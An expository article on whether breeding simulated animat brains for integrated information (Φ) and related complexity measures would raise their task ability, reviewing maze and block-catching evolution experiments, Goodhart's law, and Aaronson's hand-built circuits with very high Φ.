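# Selecting for internal complexity: when a measure that tracks ability can be raised without ability

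## Measures of what happens inside a brain, and what it means to select for them

An internal measure is a number that researchers compute from the structure or activity of a brain or network, without looking at how well it performs any task. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have devised several such measures to quantify how complex a brain's activity is or how closely its parts work together. The best known is integrated information, written Φ, which belongs to a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have since used these measures too, mostly to study whether they are related to a network's abilities rather than to consciousness.

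A measure of what happens inside a brain sometimes does track ability. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats to run a maze and found that the fitter ones had higher integrated information (Φ). Animats are simulated agents with a few sensors, a brain of a few units, and motors. Suppose an experimenter instead ignored the maze score and bred from the animats with the highest Φ. Would their descendants also get better at running the maze?

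The correlation does not settle this, because it describes only animats whose ancestors were all selected for maze-running. Breeding for Φ would fill the population with brains that the original experiment never sampled. What those brains might look like depends on what Φ and related measures count.

### Entropy and information

Three quantities from information theory go into all of these measures.

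Entropy, H(X), is the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone looks at it. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Let X be the toss of a fair coin. If Y is the toss of an unrelated coin, it doesn't help predict X, and H(X | Y) stays at 1 bit. If Y is a photograph showing how the first coin landed, H(X | Y) is 0. If Y is a report from a friend who misreports one toss in ten, H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits.

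Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y: I(X : Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). The other coin carries 0 bits about the first, the photograph carries 1 bit, and the unreliable friend carries 0.53. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, expects information to be linked to survival because it allows its owner to predict better than chance, and so has value wherever prediction does.

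### Neural complexity

Entropy alone makes a poor measure of complexity. As Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, points out, a system in which every state is equally likely has the highest entropy of all, and nobody would call pure noise complex. In 1994 Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that avoids this, neural complexity, which is high when units are both specialised and coordinated. The full version compares groups of units of every size. Yaeger uses a cheaper one that compares each unit with the rest of the network:

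C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the rest)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one unit given the states of all the others. Subtracting the sum from H(X) leaves the entropy that is not unique to any single unit.

Two independent random bits have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and seeing one leaves the other fully uncertain, so C = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Two identical bits have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and seeing one determines the other, so C = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit. Adding a third identical bit leaves C at 1 bit. If two bits are independent and a third is on exactly when only one of them is on, the joint entropy is 2 bits and any two determine the third, so C = 2 − (0 + 0 + 0) = 2 bits. Any two of these three bits are independent of each other, so the coordination shows up only when all three are measured together.

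### Integrated information and its cheap substitute

Φ is the information that a system loses when it is divided into parts in the way that loses the least. In principle, finding that division means trying every way of dividing the system and comparing each result with the intact system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* uses a digital camera as its example. The photodiodes in the sensor do not influence one another, so cutting the sensor in half loses no information, and Φ for the whole sensor is 0 however detailed the picture.

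One disconnected unit brings the Φ of an entire network down to 0, because Φ is measured at the weakest cut and separating that unit from the rest loses no information. Adami and others who study evolving networks therefore find the main complex, the subset of units with the highest Φ, and report its Φ.

Φ refers to different quantities in different versions of integrated information theory, because each version changes how to divide the system and how to measure the resulting loss. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2026) computed measures in the style of versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 on the same simulated agents. The values were on very different scales, and the 2.0-style measure correlated only weakly with the other two.

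Φ is also very expensive to compute. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, call the exact calculation cumbersome for brains of 16 units and essentially infeasible beyond 24; for a nematode worm with 302 neurons there are some 10⁴⁵⁷ partitions to check. They use Φ-atomic instead, which skips the search and cuts the network into single units:

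Φ-atomic = Σ H(Xᵢ,ₜ | Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about a unit's earlier state given only that unit's later state. The last term is the same quantity for the whole network. The difference is what an observer misses by following the units one at a time. Schossau and colleagues consider this a very good approximation to Φ, but Adami expects it to overestimate Φ because a group of neurons that acts as one unit is counted more than once.

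Four networks of two units show how the numbers behave. The values are in bits, averaged over random starting states.

| What the two units do at each step | Neural complexity | Φ-atomic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each takes a fresh random value | 0 | 0 |
| Each keeps its old value | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy the same outside coin, tossed afresh | 1 | 1 |
| They swap values | 0 | 2 |

In the swapping pair, neither unit's present value carries information about its own previous value, but the two present values together determine the pair's previous state. Neural complexity is calculated from the units' values at a single moment, so it does not detect the swap. The pair with the common coin has a Φ-atomic of 1 bit even though the units are not connected, so the measure includes correlation as well as interaction.

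### Measures that reach outside the brain

Predictive information is how much knowing the present state of a system, or of its sensors, reduces uncertainty about the next state. For sensors, it is I(Sₜ : Sₜ₊₁). A sensor facing a blank wall has no entropy and so no predictive information. A sensor full of random noise has high entropy but no predictive information, because one reading doesn't help predict the next. A light that alternates between on and off gives 1 bit. High values require input that is both varied and predictable. Researchers also compute versions that link sensors to the next movement, or movements to the next sensor reading. The versions can behave differently, so it matters which one an experiment uses.

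Representation, R, is the information that a brain's internal states M carry about the environment E beyond what the sensors S carry at that moment: R = I(E : M | S). Suppose an animat sees which way up a coin is before a cup covers it. If one of the animat's memory units still holds heads or tails, R is 1 bit. When the cup is lifted and the sensors detect the coin again, R falls to 0, even though the memory has not changed. Schossau and colleagues describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". They concede that it is not strictly an internal measure, because calculating it requires knowing the state of the world.

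### Breeding for a task, for a measure or for both

An evolutionary algorithm needs variation, scoring and reproduction. Schossau and colleagues start with 100 genomes, each a string of bytes that specifies a Markov brain, which is a network of on/off units joined by logic gates. A program builds each brain, runs it on a task and gives it a score, called its fitness. Genomes with higher fitness leave more copies, the copying introduces random mutations, and the cycle repeats 10,000 times. The experimenters don't design any of the brains and steer their evolution only through the score.

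When animats are selected for task performance, such as how many falling blocks they correctly catch or avoid, any Φ their brains evolve is a by-product. Selection can instead use an internal measure alone. The animats may still face the same blocks, but catching them doesn't directly affect how many descendants they leave. Yaeger ran a simulation that selected only for neural complexity.

A third option combines the two. Schossau and colleagues multiply them:

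fitness = 1.1^α × (κ / κₘₐₓ + 1)

Here α is task performance, κ is the value of the internal measure and κₘₐₓ is its theoretical maximum. The second factor ranges only from 1 to 2. Since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95, raising the measure from zero to its theoretical maximum increases fitness about as much as handling seven more of the 80 blocks correctly. Task performance therefore still has the most influence on fitness, and the measure matters mainly between animats that perform about equally well. The measure is included to preserve mutations that improve a brain before the improvement shows in behaviour. If fitness depended only on task performance, such a mutation would not affect it and could be lost by chance.

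### No useful output required

Φ, Φ-atomic and neural complexity are calculated only from a system's internal states. Their formulas have no term for the task, so a brain can score high on them without producing any useful output. The swapping pair would keep its 2 bits of Φ-atomic even if the animat containing it drove in circles until it starved. Predictive information and R also involve sensors or the environment, but they have no term for success either, and an animat may carry accurate information about an approaching threat without moving.

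Schossau and colleagues argue that a measure worth adding to the score should be "agnostic of performance", because one that already predicted performance would add nothing new to the selection. However, this means a brain can raise the measure without performing any better.

A system can also perform well while scoring low on these measures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a machine whose circuits have no feedback loops could imitate human behaviour perfectly and have little or no Φ. Adami gives the example of an animat that has memorized its route. Its fitness is high, but its predictive information is low because its movements hardly depend on its sensors.

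These points are about definitions, and a definition can permit things that evolution never finds. Langer and colleagues did find a similar case with another internal quantity, free energy. Their simulated agents steer around a racetrack and learn by minimising free energy, which here is how surprising each new observation is under the agent's own model of the world. The experimenters also gave them a preference for staying off the walls. Over a thousand runs at each of three model sizes, free energy had almost no correlation with the share of time that an agent stayed clear of the walls (Pearson coefficients between 0.01 and −0.11). A small number of agents reached very low free energy with a success rate close to 0. An agent that touches a wall gets stuck and can only turn on the spot, so its observations are presumably easy to predict. Excluding agents with a final success rate below 2%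 moved the coefficients to between −0.2 and −0.31, so a few degenerate cases had hidden most of a modest correlation.

Work on living tissue hints at something similar. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports that integrated information in cultured cortical neurons varied with how much the network was updating its beliefs about its input, and did not directly reflect how well the network performed.

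### Goodhart's law

Economists have known a general form of the problem since 1975, when Charles Goodhart remarked in a paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually appears as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

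Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The examples below come from *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that introduced their work, and all use the correlation between height and basketball skill.

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the error in it. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6'3".
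- Extremal: very high values of the measure may occur only where the old relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: changing one of two correlated things need not change the other. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball, having noticed that good players are tall.
- Adversarial: people with other aims learn what the measure is and bend it to suit themselves. Aspiring players lie about their height.

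For the animats, the regressional form would be the least serious problem. Suppose Φ equals ability plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Animats with high Φ would then be above average in ability by, on average, half as much as they are above average in Φ. Selecting for Φ would be inefficient, but ability would still rise with every generation.

Extremal failure could be much worse. The maze correlation covers only the values of Φ that maze-running produced, and direct selection for Φ may go beyond them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a special kind of selection pressure, because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. A population can therefore move far outside the range in which the correlation was observed.

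The causal form depends on why Φ rose in the first place. Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* (2015) suggests that when units and connections are scarce, an integrated brain can fit in more functions. If that is right, integration results from a demanding task combined with a limited number of units and connections. Selecting directly for Φ rewards integration without requiring the functions, so a brain may become integrated without performing any of them. The adversarial form hardly applies here, because it requires a party with its own aims, and a brain of a dozen logic gates has none.

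Goodhart's law is a tendency with exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation in one setting does not establish that maximising the measure maximises the goal, and that not every such measure becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two differ by a very large amount. Raising the measure further can become useless for the goal (the weak version of the law) or harm it (the strong version), and long tails favour harm. Simple circuits can have very high Φ, which looks like a long tail.

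Whether an experiment shows the law also depends on the baseline. For reward functions in machine learning, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses some ordinary pattern of behaviour as the baseline. A measure is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal under that behaviour, and optimising it is reward hacking if the true goal ends up worse off than under that behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. Optimising for average speed broke this correlation and gave worse commutes than ordinary driving. The choice of baseline is less obvious for animats. Almost any population bred for something else will look like a failure next to animats bred for mazes, but if the baseline is random brains, even a slight talent for mazes would count in favour of Φ.

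## Maze-running and block-catching agents: integrated information rises with fitness

The case for treating Φ as a sign of ability began with a maze experiment by Edlund and colleagues. They built a long row of walls, each with one door at a random position, and scored their animats on how quickly they got through. Each doorway contained a beacon, a single bit that was on if the next door lay to the right and off if it lay to the left or straight ahead. An animat could read the beacon only while standing in the doorway, so it needed one bit of memory to use the signal at the next wall, where it had to turn one way or the other.

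The brain has 12 on/off units. Six are sensors, of which three detect obstacles in front, two detect walls at the sides and one reads the beacon. Two are motors, and the other four have no direct link to the outside and are free for memory or calculation. Edlund and colleagues ran 64 separate evolutions of 50,000 generations, with 300 animats in each. They changed the maze every 100 generations so that no population could adapt to one layout.

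In the most successful run, the animats of generation 2,000 went through a door if they were in front of it and otherwise wandered at random. By generation 14,000 they moved in one direction along a wall and turned back when they hit the side, but they still ignored the beacon. Around generation 15,000 one internal unit began to store the beacon's value, and Φ and the other internal measures changed markedly at about the same time. The final brain reached 88% of the maximum fitness. The experimenters' hand-written controller reached only 93%, because the logic gates in this experiment are always slightly random.

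To compare the runs, Edlund and colleagues took one late animat from each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between fitness and each of six measures. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was highest for the Φ of the main complex, at 0.94, followed by Φ-atomic at 0.78, and the lowest was 0.34. The team concluded that such measures could quantify how functionally complex a brain is "even in the absence of fitness data". If so, an experimenter could identify able brains without testing them.

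A good part of the 0.94 correlation may come from whether an animat evolved the memory needed to use the beacon. No animat can exceed 70% fitness without using the beacon, and the runs separate clearly into those that evolved this memory and those that did not. If two such groups were equally large, and Φ were higher in the abler group but unrelated to fitness within each, the rank correlation would already be 0.75.

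### A minimum without a maximum

In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) repeated the experiment with 126 new evolutionary histories of 60,000 generations. The correlation between Φ and fitness across histories, calculated as before, fell from 0.94 to 0.79. They also calculated the correlation within each history, by tracing the ancestors of the final fittest animat and measuring one every 1,000 generations. These 126 correlations had a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.24, or a standard deviation of about 0.5. Because correlations only range from −1 to 1, a spread that wide means Φ and fitness can hardly have been related in some lineages.

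When Φ is plotted against fitness, the points have a sharp lower edge that rises with fitness. At each level of fitness, many animats lie just above this edge and none lie below it. There is no upper edge apart from the theoretical ceiling of 12 bits for a brain of 12 units. Φ-atomic, the predictive information of the whole brain, and the mutual information between sensors and motors all showed a similar pattern, though the edge was sharpest for Φ. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an animat needs a minimum complexity to reach a given fitness. Once it has that minimum, it can become more complex with no change in fitness.

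The surplus is the part of an internal measure's value above the minimum that the task requires. A hand-designed brain nicknamed Einstein runs the maze about as well as these slightly random gates allow, and its values are just above the minimum for that fitness. It has a Φ of 1.68 bits, a Φ-atomic of 5.06 bits and predictive information of 2.98 bits. Its sensors and motors share 1.08 bits out of a possible 2.

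The simulation did not select for networks as economical as the one Einstein's designers built. Extra processing carries no penalty there, whereas in a real brain it uses energy, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Even Edlund's best animat had three internal units that were connected to the network but made no difference to its fitness.

The lower edge also accounts for the weaker correlation. According to Joshi and colleagues, the correlation is strong when most animats lie close to the edge and weakens as more of them lie well above it. The original correlation of 0.94 would then describe animats with little surplus Φ. Selection for maze-running neither favors nor penalizes this surplus, but selection for Φ would reward a surplus bit exactly as much as one the animat needs to find the door.

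The edge appears in the data, but nobody has proved that it must exist. It could lie elsewhere for a different task or body.

### Falling blocks and the demand for memory

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, varied how much memory the task demands. Their animats have two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks of different widths fall diagonally, and the animat must move sideways to catch some widths and avoid others. The sensors point straight up with a gap between them, so an animat has to work out a block's direction from successive readings. The team ran 50 evolutionary histories for each of four tasks, again over 60,000 generations.

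The team calculated Φ using version 3.0 of integrated information theory and also counted concepts. A concept is a unit or group of units whose influence on the brain's past and future states cannot be reduced to the influence of its parts. Four hidden units can form at most 15 concepts.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widths to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
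| Widths to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Average final fitness | 94% | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Correlation of fitness with number of concepts | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of fitness with Φ | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Highest fitness reached with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |

In Task 1 only the wider block can cover both sensors at once, so the animat can tell the two blocks apart from a single reading and needs memory only for the direction. Neither block in Task 2 is wide enough for that, so the animat also needs memory for the width. Task 3 has blocks of four widths but requires about as much memory as Task 2. In Task 4 the animat has to combine readings from at least three time steps. Among animats of similar fitness, both Φ and the number of concepts were lowest in Task 1 and highest in Task 4.

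The correlations in the table are averages of values calculated within single histories. They compare with Joshi's 0.69, not with Edlund's 0.94, and even then Φ was a poor guide to fitness in the easier tasks. (The version of Φ is also different.)

Many of the best players had no integration. Thirteen histories produced perfect players of Task 1, and in seven of them the final animat had a Φ of 0. The same was true of six of the 22 histories that produced perfect players of Task 2. The hidden units in these brains store memory by feeding back onto themselves, not by forming loops with one another. This self-feedback adds nothing to Φ because a single unit cannot be cut in two. In Task 3, only one lineage played perfectly, and only for a while. In Task 4, the best animat reached 97.7% with an average Φ of 1.13, and all eight lineages above 90% had integrated brains.

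For Tasks 1 and 2, then, the minimum Φ for perfect play is zero, and any Φ a perfect player has is surplus. Cutting the feedback loops in one of the integrated brains would presumably still ruin its play, but another brain of the same size can do the task without any such loops.

Two of the lineages that achieved perfect performance in Task 1 did so in opposite ways. One stayed at about 87.5% with a Φ of 0 until a feedback loop formed at generation 51,712, and by the next measurement, 512 generations later, it was playing perfectly. In the other, Φ rose above 0 early, as fitness first increased. At generation 13,824 the loop disappeared, Φ returned to 0, and fitness jumped. Selection for Φ would have favoured the first lineage's change but eliminated the second's.

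Perfect play requires neither high Φ nor high representation, R. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) re-examined the block-catching task with 13 perfect strains and found that the animats had low R and did not seem to need much information about the type of block beyond what their sensors registered at that moment.

Surplus integration may become useful later. The perfect integrated brains in Task 1 showed 332 different patterns of behaviour across all lineages and generations, against 44 for the perfect brains with a Φ of 0. A more varied population is more likely to contain an animat that suits a new situation. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, took perfectly adapted animats of both kinds and added new blocks to their task. When the rules for the new blocks were consistent with the old ones, the integrated animats lost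 less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. This is some evidence that integration helps brains that can already do something. The animats were selected for catching blocks throughout, so the experiment does not show what happens to brains selected for integration alone.

### Better sensors, less integration

Φ depends on the animat's sensors and motors as well as on the task. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one of the two sensors in Task 1, average fitness dropped from 94% to 83%, but Φ and the number of concepts rose to about the level of Task 4. An animat with one sensor has to remember information that a second sensor would provide directly. Disabling one motor also raised Φ, while average fitness fell to 79%.

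Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, found the same thing by adding sensors. Up to 72 identical animats shared two rooms, earning points for crossing between the rooms and losing a little for each collision. The standard animat could detect walls and other animats only in front of it. Animats that could also detect them to the left and right reached higher fitness and generally coped better when the experimenters changed the group size or the layout of the walls. Most of these animats had a Φ of 0, and their average Φ was the lowest of all the designs, so choosing among the designs by Φ would have eliminated this one first.

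Animats that could not detect one another did badly. Most also had low Φ, but some outliers had high values, and Fischer and colleagues note that integration "can be high even if there is no reasonable fitness".

The minimum that Joshi and colleagues found is therefore specific to small brains with few sensors. Albantakis and colleagues note that, with enough units and time steps, a brain with a Φ of 0 could in principle solve any task.

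### When Φ falls as performance improves

In some experiments Φ fell as the agents evolved. Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, evolved animats that had to learn during their lives which of their four actions moved them forward, turned them left, turned them right or did nothing. Arrows on the floor showed the way to a goal, and each animat faced all 24 possible assignments of the actions. Only 13 of 200 runs produced good learners, and in those 13 the average Φ-atomic declined over 200,000 generations.

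Sheneman and colleagues found a lower edge here too, though they drew it by hand because there is no proper way to fit one. They explain the decline by noting that random brains can have a high Φ-atomic whether or not they perform well. A lineage can start far above the edge and lose Φ-atomic while its fitness increases, until it meets the edge, which rises with fitness.

Pae and Krichmar (2025), in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, evolved simulated robots to steer towards or away from a light. Fitness depended on how closely a robot's path matched an ideal robot's. Φ fell in all four types of robot. In one type, a robot from an early generation with a Φ of 2.09 followed the path less accurately than a later robot with a Φ of 0, which behaved as intended. The ideal robots have no inner layer, only direct connections from light sensors to wheels, so the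 minimum Φ for this task is presumably 0. The Φ values are rough because the researchers reduced each neuron's activity to on or off and estimated Φ from 1,000 recorded steps.

The starting point probably matters as well. The robots' inner neurons were all connected to one another from the first generation, with random weights. Albantakis and colleagues started with animats that had no connections, so Φ began at 0 and could only rise from there.

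Studies of learning in individual networks have found that integrated information can rise or fall. Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, trained a network to predict its surroundings in a small grid world without reward. A measure derived from integrated information averaged 2.98 before training and 1.42 after it. Pae attributes most of the value to the network's built-in feedback, and cites earlier work on agents trained with rewards in which the measure rose as reward improved. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* reports that integrated information in cultured neurons rose and then fell over the training sessions. If integrated information often rises and then falls during learning, the sign of its correlation with performance will depend on when the measurements stop.

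### Choosing brains by their Φ

Even in the maze, the finding is that good performance requires a certain Φ. Anyone who wants to find able brains by measuring Φ needs the converse, that a brain with high Φ is likely to perform well. The two can be very far apart. Take these invented numbers:

- One network in a million solves the task.
- Every network that solves it has high Φ.
- One network in a hundred has high Φ.

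A million networks then contain one solver and 10,000 networks with high Φ, including the solver. Choosing by Φ raises the share of solvers a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but 9,999 of the 10,000 chosen networks still fail. The correlation between having high Φ and solving the task is only about 0.01 in this population, even though every solver has high Φ.

The share of solvers among networks chosen for high Φ depends on how rare high Φ is. If only one network in 500,000 had it, half of those chosen would be solvers. The real proportion is unknown, and the hints conflict. Edlund and colleagues remark that functional networks with high Φ are not easy to evolve, whereas Sheneman's random animats could have high values of Φ-atomic from the start.

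The example also treats high Φ as a threshold, but breeding for Φ would keep favoring higher values after any threshold was passed. In a population selected for Φ alone, a brain with 2 bits that never found the first door would be chosen over Einstein, which has 1.68 bits. A good solution with Φ close to the minimum is at a disadvantage against any network with more surplus Φ.

### Switching selection off

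Joshi and colleagues ran two controls to test whether Φ would rise without selection. In the first, they picked the parents of each generation at random from the beginning, and the animats never became good at the maze. In the second, 64 populations evolved normally for 45,000 generations, by which time the highest fitness was 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. The researchers then began picking parents at random, and within 1,000 generations the highest fitness had fallen to 0.03%, with a Φ of 0.12 bits.

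This rules out one explanation of the original correlation, that Φ accumulates as mutations add connections. Without selection, mutation destroyed integration much faster than it had evolved. The controls also suggest that high Φ is uncommon among brains of this kind when nothing selects for the task, which is one reason to use Φ as a filter.

These results do not show that selecting for Φ would produce or preserve the ability to run a maze. Without selection, random mutations damage the wiring that both Φ and fitness depend on, so both would collapse even if neither contributed to the other. Testing Φ as a target would require keeping selection on and rewarding Φ instead of maze performance.

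In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016) bred animats for Φ to get integrated networks on which to test whether Φ correlates with the number and variety of states that a network can enter. The animats had no task, and each one's fitness was the Φ of its brain's most common state. Half of the 56 animats had the same layout as the block-catchers, with two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. The median Φ of this half was 1.43, compared with 1.13 for the fittest animat in Task 4. The comparison is approximate because the first figure averages over all possible states and the second over the states that occurred during play.

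Ten of the 56 animats ended up with no input from the environment, so they could not have reacted to a falling block, whatever their Φ. In the other 46, Φ was not significantly correlated with the information shared between sensors and motors (correlation −0.27). Marshall and colleagues did not score these animats on catching blocks, so it is unknown how many could have caught them.

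## Simple circuits with very high integrated information

A circuit designed by hand leaves less to guesswork than an animat bred for Φ, because everything it does follows from its wiring.

### A ring that passes bits along

One simple circuit is a ring of n on/off units in which each unit copies its left-hand neighbour at every step. The pattern of on and off units moves round the ring one place per step but otherwise stays the same. A ring of two units is the swapping pair, which has a Φ-atomic of 2 bits.

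Suppose all starting patterns are equally likely. As in the swapping pair, a unit's new value gives no clue to its own old one, so an observer who follows that unit alone is left with 1 bit of uncertainty. Over n units this adds up to n bits. An observer of the whole ring has no uncertainty at all, because turning the new pattern back one place recovers the old one. Φ-atomic is the difference between the two:

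Φ-atomic = n × 1 − 0 = n bits

No network of n on/off units can score higher, because no unit can contribute more than 1 bit.

Φ is much lower, at 2 bits whether the ring has four units or four thousand. If we cut the ring into two arcs, one bit crosses from each arc into the other at every step. An observer who follows a single arc can trace back every bit except the one that has just left it. Each arc therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the cut loses 2 bits. Any other division also severs at least two links, so no cut loses less.

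A high Φ-atomic doesn't even require a complete ring. Twelve units arranged as six separate swapping pairs have a Φ-atomic of 12 bits, the maximum for their number, but a cut between two pairs loses nothing, so the Φ of the whole network is 0. Einstein, the hand-designed maze brain, also has 12 units, and its Φ-atomic is only 5.06 bits. (Einstein's gates are slightly random, so the comparison is rough.)

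Φ-atomic takes less computation than Φ, the measure it stands in for, but is easier to inflate. A population selected for Φ-atomic could gain 2 bits each time two units began to swap values, even if neither unit was linked to a sensor, a motor or another pair. Extra pairs would add nothing to Φ until something connected them.

These figures average over all starting patterns, but the result of a single run depends on how the ring starts. A ring of four units that all start off never changes and has a Φ-atomic of 0. If two neighbouring units start on and the other two start off, its Φ-atomic is the full 4 bits.

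### Effective information and normalisation

Φ is easier to inflate than the ring suggests. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, described systems whose Φ has no upper limit. He was arguing against the claim that Φ measures how conscious a system is, so he wanted an example with enormous Φ that nobody would call conscious. His example is equally relevant to how Φ relates to ability.

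Aaronson uses a simplified definition of Φ. Divide the units into two groups, A and B. Hold the units in B at their actual values, give the units in A random values, and let the system take one step. The entropy of B's new state is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). It shows how much difference A can make to B. The loss from the cut adds the two directions:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

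In the ring, randomising one arc makes exactly one unit of the other arc uncertain, which gives 1 bit in each direction and 2 bits in total, as before.

Taking the smallest loss over all cuts would limit Φ to 2 bits for any network of on/off units, however large or intricate. A single unit can receive at most 1 bit and pass on at most 1 bit, so cutting it off from the rest never loses more than 2 bits. The ring would already reach this limit.

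Tononi's solution was to normalise the loss from each cut, dividing it by the number of units in the smaller group, and to choose the cut with the lowest result. Φ is the loss from that cut before the division, so the division is used only to choose the cut. For a ring with an even number of units, the rule picks a cut through the middle, and Φ is still 2 bits.

### A matrix that mixes everything

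Each unit in Aaronson's example holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime sufficiently larger than n. Sums wrap round at p, as hours do on a clock. Each unit can hold up to log₂ p bits.

At each step, every unit takes a weighted sum of all n current values. Unit i uses the weights 1, i, i², i³ and so on, which makes the full set of weights a Vandermonde matrix. If p is large enough, every square submatrix is invertible, so randomising any group of units makes any other group as uncertain as their sizes allow.

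If the smaller group has m units, the effective information is m log₂ p in each direction, so the loss is 2m log₂ p. Dividing by m gives every cut a normalised value of 2 log₂ p, the highest possible.

All the cuts tie for the lowest value, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use. Separating a single unit would give a Φ of 2 log₂ p, and cutting the system in half would give n log₂ p. Aaronson found nothing in Tononi's definition to break the tie, so Φ is undefined for this system.

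He got round this with what he called an "ironic little hack". He kept only the first half of the rows of the matrix and used each one twice, so that the units come in pairs that always compute the same sum. For eight units, the losses from some typical cuts are as follows, in multiples of log₂ p:

| Cut | Original matrix: loss | Original matrix: normalised | Altered matrix: loss | Altered matrix: normalised |
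| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit from seven | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One matching pair from the other six units | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two matching pairs from the other two | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With the altered matrix there is no tie. The lowest normalised value belongs to the cut through the middle that keeps matching units together, and the loss from that cut is 4 log₂ p. For n units, where n is a multiple of 4, the result is

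Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

This is half the information the units can hold. Aaronson estimated that with n around 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

The change halved the amount of mixing across the middle, yet it gave the system a large, definite Φ. Two units that compute the same sum carry no more information than one, so less is lost when a cut keeps them together. This made the middle cut the cheapest per unit, and the rule selected it. Its total loss is still large because there are so many units on each side. If ties had gone to the smallest cut, the original eight-unit system would have had a Φ of 2 log₂ p, and removing half of the mixing would have doubled it. (If ties had gone to the largest cut, the change would have halved Φ.)

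Aaronson thought that a better definition might remove this oddity, and his main argument doesn't depend on the oddity. It matters more to anyone selecting on Φ, because selection favours whatever raises Φ, and here duplicating units in the right places can raise Φ while reducing the integration it is supposed to measure.

The original matrix turns the coefficients of a polynomial into the polynomial's values at n points. Engineers use this operation in Reed–Solomon codes, which let a DVD player correct errors in the data on a disc. The operation is useful in the player because the other parts are designed to use it. It is the same fixed sum whatever the numbers represent, so a Vandermonde circuit in an animat would compute it whether the next door was to the left or the right.

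The matrix doesn't need careful design either. Aaronson notes that if p is large enough, a matrix filled with random numbers will very probably have the same property. Most systems in this family therefore have high Φ, so selecting for it would rule out few of them. But the result does not carry over directly to animats, because their units are on/off and have a few connections each.

### Integration with few wires

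A matrix in which every unit depends on every other may also seem too abstract to count. Each logic gate in a physical machine connects to only a few others, so the Φ of the actual gates might be much lower.

Aaronson's answer comes from another family of error-correcting codes, low-density parity-check codes. A parity check, computed by an XOR gate, determines whether an odd number of bits in a group are on. Each check in these codes covers only a few bits, but the checks overlap so that any large set of outputs still depends heavily on any large set of inputs.

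The wiring behind this is an expander graph. The graph has n units on the left and n on the right, with a line from each left unit to each right unit it influences. In an expander, any k units on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)k units on the right, for some fixed ε above zero, or to all n if that is fewer. Three lines per unit are enough, and drawing them at random is one way to get an expander.

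Suppose both columns represent the same units at successive moments. A cut that loses little information would have to isolate a group of units that mostly influence one another. In an expander, any group of up to half the units influences a group larger than itself, so some of its influence must reach outside. Expansion doesn't determine the exact value of Φ, because several outside units may receive the same information. Aaronson conceded that constructing a sparse circuit with a provably large Φ and ruling out lopsided cuts would take more work, but he was confident that someone could do it.

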